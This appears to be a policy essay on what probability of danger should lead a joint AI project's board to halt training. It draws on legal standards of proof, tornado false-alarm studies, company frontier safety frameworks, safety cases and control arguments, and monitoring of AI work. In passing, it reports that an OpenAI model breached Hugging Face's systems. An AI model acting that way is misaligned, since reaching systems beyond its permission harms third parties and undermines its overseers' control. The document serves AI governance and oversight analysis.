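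Five employees first gave answers above the lowest category. After Anthropic contacted them, 15 of the 16 employees were in the lowest category, and the other had never directly answered the question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but noted that following up only with people who give worrying answers can bias the result. It agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence outside Anthropic's report. For future surveys, it recommended adding an option below 1% or letting employees enter any percentage.

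### When another test is worth its cost

A test is worth paying for only if some result would change the board's decision. Suppose the prior probability of a crossing is 5%, a false halt costs $300 million and a missed crossing costs $3 billion. Without a test, the board should continue training, with an expected loss of $150 million. With the test that catches 80% of crossings and wrongly flags 10% of other models, it would halt after a positive result and continue after a negative one. The chance of a false halt is then 9.5%, for an expected loss of $28.5 million, and the chance of a missed crossing is 1%, for an expected loss of $30 million. The total is $58.5 million, which is $91.5 million less than without the test, so the board should be willing to pay up to $91.5 million for it.

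The next table keeps the cost of a false halt at $300 million and compares one test with two independent tests of the same quality.

| Cost ratio (F:M) | Decision without a test | Value of one test | Value of two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | Continue | $0 | $7 million |
| 1:10 | Continue | $92 million | $93 million |
| 1:100 | Halt | $0 | $171 million |

At 1:1 and 1:100, one test is worth nothing because the board would make the same decision whatever the result. Two tests are worth something because two positive results would justify a halt at 1:1 and two negative ones would justify continuing at 1:100. A board that considered each test separately would reject the first and never run both. At 1:10, the second test adds less than $2 million. These values assume that the tests make independent errors, so a second set of problems drawn from the same published papers would be worth much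 less.

The cost of a test includes the expected loss from pausing or continuing to train while the project waits for the result. In the earlier example, a two-week pause cost $15 million, and continuing for two weeks after a crossing had an expected loss of $150 million. If the probability of a crossing is 5%, continuing has an expected loss of $7.5 million, less than the cost of pausing, so the project should keep training while it waits. After a positive result raises the probability to 30%, continuing for another two weeks would have an expected loss of about $44 million, so the project should pause during any further test.

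Kaplow points out that a court might reasonably dismiss a lawsuit with fairly strong evidence if the next stage would mean searching all of a large company's documents, and let a weaker one continue if a single witness could settle it. A charter should likewise avoid a fixed rule that every result above a certain score leads to another round of tests.

Evaluators can also save money by stopping a test early. Running 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each, five times over, takes a million queries to the model (Pilditch, 2026). In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, describes software he developed that stops testing once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing much. In nine tests, the software would have removed between 57% and 97% of the planned queries and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bukkapatnam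 and Karuturi's method, which checks the results as they come in, needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent.

Stopping early is riskier when successes are rare. In the nine trials, Pilditch set the software to stop when the range of plausible success rates was less than five percentage points wide, but a range from 0% to 4% cannot show whether the rate is below 1%. By default, the software therefore requires a range one-fifth as wide when the measured rate is below 1%. None of the nine trials had a rate that low, so their savings do not show how much a project could save when testing for a rare but catastrophic ability.

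A more precise estimate is useful to a board only if it could change the board's vote. If the standard is 9.1% and no plausible result could bring the probability of a crossing below 20%, more testing would only delay the halt. A member can always put off a decision by asking for another test, so the charter should require anyone who proposes one to say beforehand which results would change the board's vote.

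## How many false halts and missed crossings each standard produces

Any standard of proof will lead to some mistakes, and the member states will want to know how many of each kind to expect. They can't work this out from the percentage in the charter alone. A charter might require 91% certainty because a false halt is ten times as bad as a missed crossing, but that doesn't mean the project will miss ten crossings for every false halt. Several legal scholars have wrongly made the equivalent inference about trials.

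### Blackstone's ratio and the 91% standard

Blackstone's remark about ten guilty people and one innocent person may mean that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, which Kaplan's formula turns into a 91% standard. Or it may mean that courts should make ten false acquittals for each false conviction. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that a 91% standard need not produce that ratio, because the ratio also depends on how well juries distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones and on what share of defendants are guilty. The same standard can produce any ratio, including one with more false convictions than false acquittals.

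Suppose a board halts training whenever the probability of a crossing is above 91%, and the project tests 1,000 models. A strong test flags 99% of models past the threshold and 1% of the others. A weaker test flags 80% and 10%. The board knows how common crossings are and applies Bayes' rule correctly.

| Models past the threshold | Test | False halts | Missed crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Strong | 9 | 1 |
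| 500 | Strong | 5 | 5 |
| 900 | Strong | 1 | 9 |
| 500 | Weaker | 0 | 500 |

With the strong test, the ratio reverses as crossings become more common. With the weaker test, a positive result raises the probability of a crossing from 50% to only 89%, so the board never halts.

Under a 91% standard, the board halts only runs that are at least ten times as likely to have crossed the threshold as not, so it can expect at least ten correct halts for every false one. But the standard puts no limit on missed crossings, which happen in the runs that the board lets continue.

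DeKay concludes that it is a mistake to want a fixed ratio of errors, and the table supports this. If half of the models have crossed the threshold, replacing the weaker test with the strong one cuts the number of errors from 500 to 10. The strong test produces five false halts and five missed crossings. A project that insisted on ten missed crossings per false halt would then have to miss 50 crossings instead of five.

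In *In re Winship* (1970), Justice John Harlan wrote that a lower standard of proof would free fewer guilty people and convict more innocent ones, so the choice of standard should depend on how harmful each mistake is. Tribe, among others, thought that a demanding criminal standard aims to make false acquittals more frequent than false convictions, and he attributed this view to Harlan. DeKay thinks Tribe misread the opinion, because Harlan did not say which mistake should be more frequent.

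Blackstone's ratio is still useful as a statement about costs. Pi and colleagues collected similar ratios from state and federal courts across the United States and used them as cost estimates from which to calculate a standard. Laudan's *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) rejects using the ratio of errors to set the criminal standard. It proposes comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with their risk of becoming the victim of someone whom a court wrongly acquitted.

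### A thousand disputes

To forecast the number of errors, drafters have to guess what evidence the board will see. Page does this for 1,000 imaginary lawsuits over toxic chemicals, and his figures also work for halts. In 300 disputes the evidence is weak, and the board puts the probability of a crossing at 10%. In 500 the evidence is suggestive and the probability is 40%, and in 200 it is strong and the probability is 80%. If these probabilities are accurate, the model has crossed the threshold in 30 of the weak cases, 200 of the suggestive ones and 160 of the strong ones, or 390 in all.

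| Standard | Runs halted | False halts | Missed crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1,000 | 610 | 0 |
| 30% | 700 | 340 | 30 |
| Preponderance (just over 50%) | 200 | 40 | 230 |
| Clear and convincing (about 75%) | 200 | 40 | 230 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt (about 91%) | 0 | 0 | 390 |

At a 30% standard, for example, the board halts every run with suggestive or strong evidence. These halts are false in 60% of the 500 suggestive cases and 20% of the 200 strong ones, for a total of 340. The board also misses the 30 crossings among the weak cases.

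Posner had written that about half of all wrong decisions under the preponderance standard favour each side, and Page used the 30% result against him. That result does not quite test the claim, because preponderance is a 50% standard, but the claim also fails at 50%, where the same cases produce 40 errors in one direction and 230 in the other.

The table also shows how much the number of errors could depend on how the board reads a vague phrase. If it read "reasonable suspicion" as 30%, close to the average in McCauliff's survey, it would make 340 false halts and miss 30 crossings. At 42%, the average in the later survey, it would make 40 false halts and miss 230 crossings.

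The next table converts these errors into losses, counting the less harmful error as one unit.

| Standard | Loss at 1:10 | Loss at 1:1 | Loss at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | **610** | 610 | 6,100 |
| 30% | 640 | 370 | 3,430 |
| Preponderance | 2,340 | **270** | 630 |
| Clear and convincing | 2,340 | **270** | 630 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 3,900 | 390 | **390** |

The lowest standard is best when a missed crossing costs ten times as much as a false halt, preponderance when the two cost the same, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt when a false halt costs ten times as much as a missed crossing. Preponderance leads to the fewest errors, 270 in all. The lowest standard leads to more than twice as many, but most of them are false halts, which are the less costly error in the case where that standard is best.

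At 1:10, where a false halt counts as 1 unit of loss and a missed crossing as 10, the 9% standard produces only 30 units less loss than the 30% standard. Halting the 300 runs with weak evidence adds 270 false halts (270 units) and prevents 30 missed crossings (300 units). The gain is small because these runs have a 10% probability of crossing, barely above the 9.1% at which halting becomes the better choice. At 1:100, the gain would be 2,730 units.

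Clear and convincing evidence ties with preponderance because none of the disputes has a probability between 50% and 75%. Suppose that in 100 of the suggestive cases the probability is 60% instead of 40%. A board that required a preponderance would halt those runs, making 40 more false halts and catching 60 more crossings than a board that required clear and convincing evidence. If the two errors were weighted equally, preponderance would be better, with a loss of 270 against 290. If a false halt were weighted three times as heavily as a missed crossing, clear and convincing evidence would be better, with a loss of 370 against 430. The choice between the two standards is therefore worth arguing about only if the drafters expect many disputes with probabilities between 50% and 75%.

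### Defending a standard that is usually wrong

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculate when the shepherd boy in Aesop's fable should have raised the alarm. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering an alarm costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, ignoring a true alarm costs $600. The boy should therefore raise the alarm whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms could then be false. The villagers stopped coming when about two-thirds of his alarms had been false.

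A board with a 9% standard would have the same problem, because it should expect 270 of its 300 halts on weak evidence to be false. A minister who said each time that the model was probably dangerous would nearly always be wrong, and the companies that lost money would remember. It would be more honest and politically safer to say beforehand that about nine in ten of these halts will be unnecessary, and that the one necessary halt justifies the cost of the other nine.

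Members can check whether this forecast is accurate. If the board's 10% estimates are right, there is only about a 4% chance that 30 such halts in a row will all be false, so a streak that long would be a good reason to suspect that the estimates are too high. Estimates that are too high could lead to the wrong choice of standard. If crossings had occurred in only 5% of the weak cases, the 30% standard would be better at 1:10, with a loss of 490 against 625.

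A warning system can be workable even with a high share of false alarms. Forecasters still issue tornado warnings in the United States, though about three-quarters of them are false, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). In the imagined disputes, 61% of the halts under a 9% standard are false.

### Whether repeated false alarms weaken compliance

A dam's warning siren in Carnation, Washington, has repeatedly sounded by mistake, and one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. After repeated false halts, a member state might similarly keep its chips running while it asked for a second opinion. Research on weather warnings gives some idea of how common this reaction is.

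*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect is large, but we can't tell from casualty figures whether the victims had ignored a warning.

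For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events about what they had done. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or any other precaution. The researchers estimated that a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting. People seemed unaware of the ratio. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as a one or two on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas had been false. Only 11% of the sample responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

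Lim and colleagues found no such effect in surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states. A county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken precautions. Of those surveyed, 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings, and 44% agreed that it would make them more critical of those warnings. But false alarms were already common in these counties, where the ratio averaged about 87%, so the surveys provide little evidence about what happens when false alarms go from occasional to common.

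Experiments avoid the problem that counties differ in many ways besides their false alarms. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), participants used a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that participants followed the advice less often when it included nine more false alarms, for a total of 38 false recommendations out of 56. The effect was moderate. A very low rate of false alarms also led to worse decisions, and slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference.

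*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 2,000 people in Britain. Over ten imaginary seasons, participants said how much of a 500-point budget they would pay for protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, some had accurate forecasts and others had forecasts that gave a false alarm about half the time. When a warning came in the tenth season, people who had received accurate forecasts offered 330 points on average, and people who had received false alarms offered 305. The stated probability of extreme weather affected offers much more than the earlier false alarms did.

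False alarms therefore probably weaken compliance, but in the experiments most people kept responding to warnings. It is hard to say whether governments would be more tolerant of false alarms. Sheltering from a tornado takes a family a few minutes, whereas a halt might cost a project $300 million. But unlike a family deciding alone whether to shelter, a member state has signed a charter, sees the evidence and has a vote.

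### How erosion raises the halting probability

If false halts make members less likely to obey later ones, F rises. Suppose F is 1 and M is 10, and one in every 20 false halts leads a member to ignore a later halt that was needed. Each false halt then causes an average of 0.05 missed crossings, adding 0.5 to F. This raises F to 1.5 and the probability at which the board should halt from 9.1% to 13%, so the board should now let the 300 runs with weak evidence continue. In the imagined disputes, the 9% standard would lead to a loss of 915 and the 30% standard to a loss of 810. The two losses would be equal if just one needed halt were ignored for every 90 false halts.

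Missed crossings could also damage trust. Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and others in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service. In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment, though, people who had experienced many missed alarms offered more for protection after a warning, an average of 349 points. If a missed crossing damaged compliance as much as a false halt, M would rise to 10.5 and the halting probability would be 12.5%, just below 13%. The two effects do not cancel because adding 0.5 raises F by half but M by only a twentieth.

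Erosion matters much less when false halts are the worse error. If a false halt is 10 times as bad as a missed crossing, one ignored halt for every 20 false ones would raise F only from 10 to 10.05.

Roulston and Smith find the same pattern in a model where fewer people obey warnings as the warning threshold falls. With a higher threshold, forecasters miss more storms, but more people act on the warnings. When protection costs 1% of the possible loss, forecasters should warn at a probability of 1% if everyone obeys. If users are moderately impatient, the best threshold can be about 30%, and using it cuts the expected cost by more than half.

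Roulston and Smith assumed a link between thresholds and compliance for illustration rather than measuring it. In the case that leads to a 30% threshold, only about 40% of people would obey warnings issued at 1%, compared with 79% at 30%. The British experiment found a far smaller drop, so drafters should not copy the 30% figure, but they should still expect compliance to erode most under low standards. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, which models flood warnings, makes trust depend on the warning system's recent successes and failures. If member states behave the same way, a new project with no past successes would be especially vulnerable to losing their trust after a few early false halts.

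American forecasters have already tried to reduce false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false in 2011, a devastating year for tornadoes. According to Lim and colleagues, the national false-alarm ratio has fallen since 2012, but forecasters also detect a smaller share of tornadoes and give less notice of them. Simmons and Sutter had earlier estimated that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. So even a large drop in compliance with warnings does not prove that the threshold for issuing them is too low.

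A board can reduce the erosion of compliance from false halts, without raising its standard of proof, by publishing the probability behind each halt. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions. A false halt also does not disprove a statement such as "We put the chance of a crossing at 10%."

Where erosion justifies a higher standard, the drafters should raise the percentage in the charter and leave the evaluators' estimates unchanged. Roulston and Smith likewise think that forecasters who publish probabilities should always give their best estimate, however the public reacts. An evaluator who reports 5% instead of 10% to spare the project another false halt in effect doubles the standard of proof without telling the board.

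## Requiring proof of danger or proof of safety

After several false halts, a member state might propose that the project stop a run only when its evaluators have proved the model dangerous. A state more worried about missed crossings might want every run to stop unless the developers prove the model safe. Either wording can express any standard of proof, and the percentage required for proof matters more than which side has to reach it.

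### One standard in two forms

The board should halt when p, the probability of a crossing, is above p*, which is equivalent to halting when 1 − p, the probability of no crossing, is below 1 − p*. For example, "halt if a crossing is more than 10% likely" stops the same runs as "halt unless the model is at least 90% likely to be below the threshold".

| Cost ratio (F:M) | Halt if the probability of a crossing is above | Continue only if the probability of no crossing is at least |
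|---|---|---|
| 1:9 | 10% | 90% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9:1 | 90% | 10% |

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false halt, developers have to prove safety to 90% probability, which is about what American judges mean by proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If a false halt is nine times as bad as a missed crossing, evaluators instead have to prove danger to that standard.

Drafters can make a serious mistake by shifting the burden of proof to the other side but keeping the same percentage. Replacing "the evaluators must prove danger to 90%" with "the developers must prove safety to 90%" lowers p* from 90% to 10%. The ratio of F to M that would justify the standard falls from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81. In the imagined dispute, the evaluators put the probability of a crossing at 60% and the developers put it at 15%. On either estimate, the run could continue under the original clause but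 would have to halt under the new one.

### Missing evidence and the cost of tests

The equivalence assumes that the board acts on a probability. In practice, people who hear that developers "must prove safety" expect them to produce some evidence. Suppose that only 5% of similar models have crossed the threshold. A new model is then 95% likely to be below it before anyone runs a test, so its developers meet a 90% standard without producing any evidence.

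Lawyers avoid this result by separating two burdens. Kaplow distinguishes the burden of persuasion, which is how convincing the evidence must be, from the burden of production, which is how much evidence a party must present to avoid losing by default. A charter needs both, and it can set the burden of persuasion at p* and require the developers to submit the results of specified tests before each checkpoint or halt training.

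Whoever holds the evidence should usually bear the burden of production. Developers know what was in the training data and how earlier versions of the model behaved, while outside evaluators may have to ask for both. If the developers refuse, the board can treat the refusal as evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose developers would hand over their records for 90% of models below the threshold but only 30% of models past it. A refusal is then seven times as likely after a crossing, so it would raise the probability of a crossing from 5% to about 27%.

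The wording also affects who pays for tests. If a rule requires proof of danger, a run continues when the evaluators cannot afford the test that would have stopped it, even if that test would have saved the project far more than it cost. Developers who must prove safety have a reason to pay for tests, because they want to continue, but they also have a reason to choose which results to show.

Suppose the probability of a crossing is 20% before testing, and a test catches 80% of crossings and wrongly flags 10% of other models. One negative result lowers the probability to about 5%, so a board that halts training above 10% would let it continue. But if the developers ran three independent tests and would have shown the board any negative result they got, that result is much weaker evidence, because nearly half of the models past the threshold would pass at least one of the three. The probability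 is then about 11%, and the board should halt training. The charter should therefore require developers to register every test before they run it and report every result. Paying for the tests from a common fund would also prevent a small evaluation budget from determining the outcome.

### How AI companies word their triggers

AI companies use both wordings, though more often to decide when to add safeguards than when to stop training. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced a set of fixed tests with a requirement to show that each model was far enough below the company's capability thresholds. It could not show this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had not concluded that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It released Opus 4 with stricter security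 and filters against weapons-related requests.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

A more recent case involved training as well as release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its "Critical" threshold. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI added monitoring and isolation, and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first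 time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks that summer for a different reason: another of its models had breached Hugging Face's systems. It held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. It restarted the run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI announced no new halt, because it considered its safeguards sufficient.

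OpenAI, then, required safeguards when it was unsure whether a crossing had occurred, but did not require a halt even after a confirmed crossing if those safeguards were in place. The halting formula can justify this difference, because a measure with a lower cost needs weaker evidence. If safeguards would avert the same harm as a halt at a fifth of the cost, their standard of proof is a fifth as high, and there is no reason to halt unless the project cannot install them. Safeguards still take computing power, however. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors.

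One of OpenAI's internal rules comes close to requiring conclusive proof of safety. If its monitors report a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing one task for a few hours does very little harm, so it is reasonable to pause even when the probability of a real violation is extremely low.

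"Cannot rule out" is a poor standard for a charter, though. Testing can never rule out an ability completely, so the phrase taken literally covers every model. The companies must have had some level of doubt in mind, but they did not publish it as a number. Astra's later classification shows that the concern about it was justified, but drafters cannot infer from one case how often such concerns are justified.

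#### The frameworks behind these decisions

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that 12 companies had published by December 2025. All 12 described safeguards for deployed models, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The conditions differ in what someone has to establish and what happens next.

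| Company | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Tests demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold | Add safeguards, and do not deploy without adequate ones |
| Meta | A model appears to make a catastrophic threat scenario uniquely possible | Pause development and investigate |
| Microsoft | The company cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk it has identified | Pause development and deployment |
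| OpenAI | A model has reached a Critical threshold | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Magic | Scores pass a set level before tests for dangerous abilities are ready | Halt development until the tests are ready |

Meta's policy is the closest to the staged halts that suit a joint project. Meta pauses development on the appearance of danger alone, and extends the pause if its investigation finds no other barrier to a catastrophe and no adequate safeguard. xAI sets numerical thresholds for test scores, but not for how certain it must be about a model's danger. One of its conditions for deployment is that a model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Two people could agree that a model met this condition and still disagree about how likely it was to be dangerous.

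The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts the burden of proof on developers. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with development only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding. But the companies determine this themselves, and the code doesn't define "acceptable" as a fixed probability.

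*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company with this much discretion can choose its standard of proof after seeing the test results.

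Some of these policies have changed since the reviews. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but Anthropic's own commitment to do so now depends on what its competitors do. It will delay development if it clearly leads in highly capable models and cannot yet make the argument, or if its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not matched. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy's lead developer acknowledges a move away from "hard commitments".

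Anthropic argues that if one company stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. A halt by one company therefore averts less harm than a halt by all of them.

OpenAI's policy was changing too. Its 2025 framework was still the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was revising it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

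### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that developers use in safety cases for AI: that the model lacks the dangerous ability (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had that ability (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful (alignment).

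Only an inability argument lowers the probability of a crossing. The other two concern what would happen after a crossing, so they lower M. In the biological-weapons example, the standard is 6% because a $300 million halt would avert $5 billion in harm. If the developers convince the board that new filters would stop 90% of that harm, the halt would avert only $500 million and the standard rises to 60%. The filters are not evidence about whether the model has crossed the threshold, so if the board also lowered its estimate of that probability because of them, it would count the same safeguard twice.

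#### Westover's objections

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) objects to making safety cases the main control on AI progress. Under such a rule, a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and halt development if it could not. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let development continue. They would probably approve dangerous models, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' endorsement.

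Westover also argues that the rule would act too late. A company that nearly has a dangerous model could lose it, or the methods for making it, to thieves before anyone decides whether to deploy it. Other countries would also find a promise to stop later harder to believe than a costly pause now. Without clear criteria, auditors could favour some companies over others. A lesser worry is that the rule might stop development for too long and let an adversary get ahead.

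The claim that nobody can make a convincing case is weaker when applied to threshold crossings, because it concerns models that are already capable enough to be dangerous. A board judging a crossing has to decide whether a model has reached that point, and developers can often show that it falls well short. Anthropic expects that early safety cases about sabotage by AI systems may be fairly simple and rest mainly on the models' limited capabilities. The case gets harder to make as models approach the threshold, when a halt is also more likely to be necessary.

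A standard that nobody can meet is not necessarily a bad one. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false halt and no developer can show that a model is 90% likely to be below the threshold, an honest board will halt training. Westover wants a slower pace anyway, so the main danger is that the board will not be honest.

A board can guard against weak approvals by treating each approval as fallible evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance before the audit that a model has crossed the threshold, and that auditors approve 95% of models below the threshold and 40% of models past it. Approval then lowers the probability to 9.5%, and a board that halts training above 10% lets it continue. If commercial pressure leads the auditors to approve 80% of models past the threshold, approval lowers the probability only to about 17%, and the board should halt. The project could estimate these rates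 by giving auditors some safety cases with deliberate flaws and counting how many they catch.

Neither standard helps if the board is under the same pressure as the auditors, because a board that wants to continue can reject evidence of danger as easily as it can accept a weak safety case. Westover's preferred stopgaps avoid this problem because they don't depend on judgments about individual models. They include barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research and limiting the computing power they spend on such research. These rules also slow harmless work, but they are a sensible backstop where members don't trust the board. A joint project could set fixed limits on all research and also apply a standard of proof to disputed models.

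Drafters can answer the objection about timing by setting the capability threshold lower, and the objection about theft by making adequate security a separate condition for training. Favouritism would remain a risk, but it would be easier to detect if board members had to record their probabilities, because anyone could then compare how the board treated similar models.

### How a standard changes what developers do

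Kaplow's work raises a deeper problem for the formula: people who know the standard of proof may act differently from the start. A low standard deters some harmful acts, because offenders are more likely to be penalized, but it also discourages some useful acts, because innocent people are more likely to be penalized by mistake. The formula leaves out these effects because it compares only the consequences of halting and continuing once the evidence is in, as a doctor does when deciding whether to treat a patient.

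Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, models this choice. Some people can commit an act that harms others, and some can commit a harmless act that looks similar. The government examines a share of all acts and penalizes those for which the evidence is strong enough. People act if their benefit exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of being examined times the chance of being penalized if examined times the size of the penalty.

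Suppose the government examines half of all acts and the penalty is a $100 million fine. At the current standard of proof, it fines 80% of the harmful acts it examines and 10% of the harmless ones, so the expected penalty is $40 million for a harmful act and $5 million for a harmless one. A lower standard would raise those shares to 90% and 20%, and the expected penalties to $45 million and $10 million.

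The lower standard deters harmful acts that are worth between $40 million and $45 million to the people who commit them. If each act does $200 million in harm, deterring one saves a net $157.5 million or so on average. The lower standard also chills harmless acts worth between $5 million and $10 million, and chilling one loses about $7.5 million on average. So the lower standard is better unless it chills more than 21 harmless acts for each harmful one it deters.

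The result depends on how many people are close enough to the margin to change their minds. The calculation does not include the probability that a particular defendant did something harmful, which is the basis of the usual standards.

Kaplow also finds that a stricter standard can increase the number of mistaken penalties. Suppose that requiring stronger proof of danger leads the board to halt 15% of harmless training runs instead of 20%, but developers respond by starting 100 such runs instead of 50. False halts then rise from 10 to 15.

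Kaplow's model fits AI training imperfectly because the people in it know whether their acts are harmful, while developers often don't know whether an AI model will cross a threshold until they have trained it. A low standard of proof can't deter developers from crossings they don't foresee, though it can still make them more careful or lead them to give up useful runs.

### Whether developers gain from testing

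The effect on testing may matter most, since the board depends on tests for its evidence. The next table shows how testing changes a developer's chance of a halt if the charter leaves testing voluntary. It uses the test that catches 80% of crossings and wrongly flags 10% of other models.

| Rule | Probability of a crossing before testing | Chance of a halt without a test | Chance of a halt with a test |
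|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators must prove danger to 60% | 20% | 0% | 24% |
| Developers must prove safety to 90% | 20% | 100% | 24% |
| Developers must prove safety to 90% | 5% | 0% | 13.5% |

When evaluators must show a 60% chance that a model is dangerous to halt a run, a developer who wants to continue does best by not testing. Requiring developers to show a 90% chance of safety encourages testing only if the untested model falls short of that standard. A model that starts with a 20% chance of being past the threshold falls short, so the run can continue only if a test raises the chance of safety to 90%. A model that starts with a 5% chance already meets the standard, and the rule discourages testing it because a positive result would stop the run.

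Magic's policy deals with this by making the absence of adequate tests a reason to halt. A joint project could do the same for every model above a certain size, however unlikely the model seems to be dangerous. It should also have independent evaluators run the tests, because a developer who can continue training only if the tests find nothing has little reason to look hard for the dangerous ability. Westover warns that safety-case rules discourage companies from giving models tasks on which the models might misbehave, such as cybersecurity tests, and that this could create a false sense of security.

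A state can avoid compulsory tests by staying out of the project. Suppose five states train equally risky models. A strict standard would prevent 80% of the harm from members' missed crossings, and a lenient one would prevent 50%. If all five states join under either standard, the strict one is better. If two refuse to join under the strict standard, it prevents only 48% of the total harm, slightly less than the lenient standard does with all five. Drafters should take a threat to leave seriously only if it is credible, since every state that dislikes halts has a reason to make one.

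### When the formula still applies

Kaplow considers the comparison with medical treatment fairly close for rules that regulate future conduct, and much less close for rules that mainly influence how people behave beforehand. A halt belongs mostly to the first group, because it is meant to prevent harm from further training of a model that already exists, and the percentage in the charter can no longer change the abilities that model already has. The formula is therefore a sound guide to a particular halt if tests are compulsory, the halt carries no penalty, and developers would have trained much the same model under a slightly different standard.

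If the standard changes what developers do, drafters should compare the total losses under each rule. Suppose a false halt loses one unit, a missed crossing loses nine, and each of 30 runs a year has a 15% probability of a crossing. A 10% standard would halt all 30 runs, for an expected loss of 25.5 units, while a 30% standard would let them continue, for an expected loss of 40.5. The 10% standard is therefore better by 15 units. If it also leads developers to abandon 20 harmless runs worth one unit each, the 30% standard becomes better by five units. But if the 10% standard also makes developers careful enough to prevent two crossings that the board would otherwise have missed, it avoids another 18 units of loss and is better by 13.

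Drafters will rarely have good estimates of these effects, so it is safer to influence developers by other means and leave the halting standard at p*. In Kaplow's model, the government can examine more acts instead of accepting weaker evidence. It can also usually raise both the penalty and the standard of proof, which deters harmful acts just as well and discourages fewer harmless ones. A joint project could inspect training runs more often and impose a heavy penalty, under a high standard of proof, for hiding test results.

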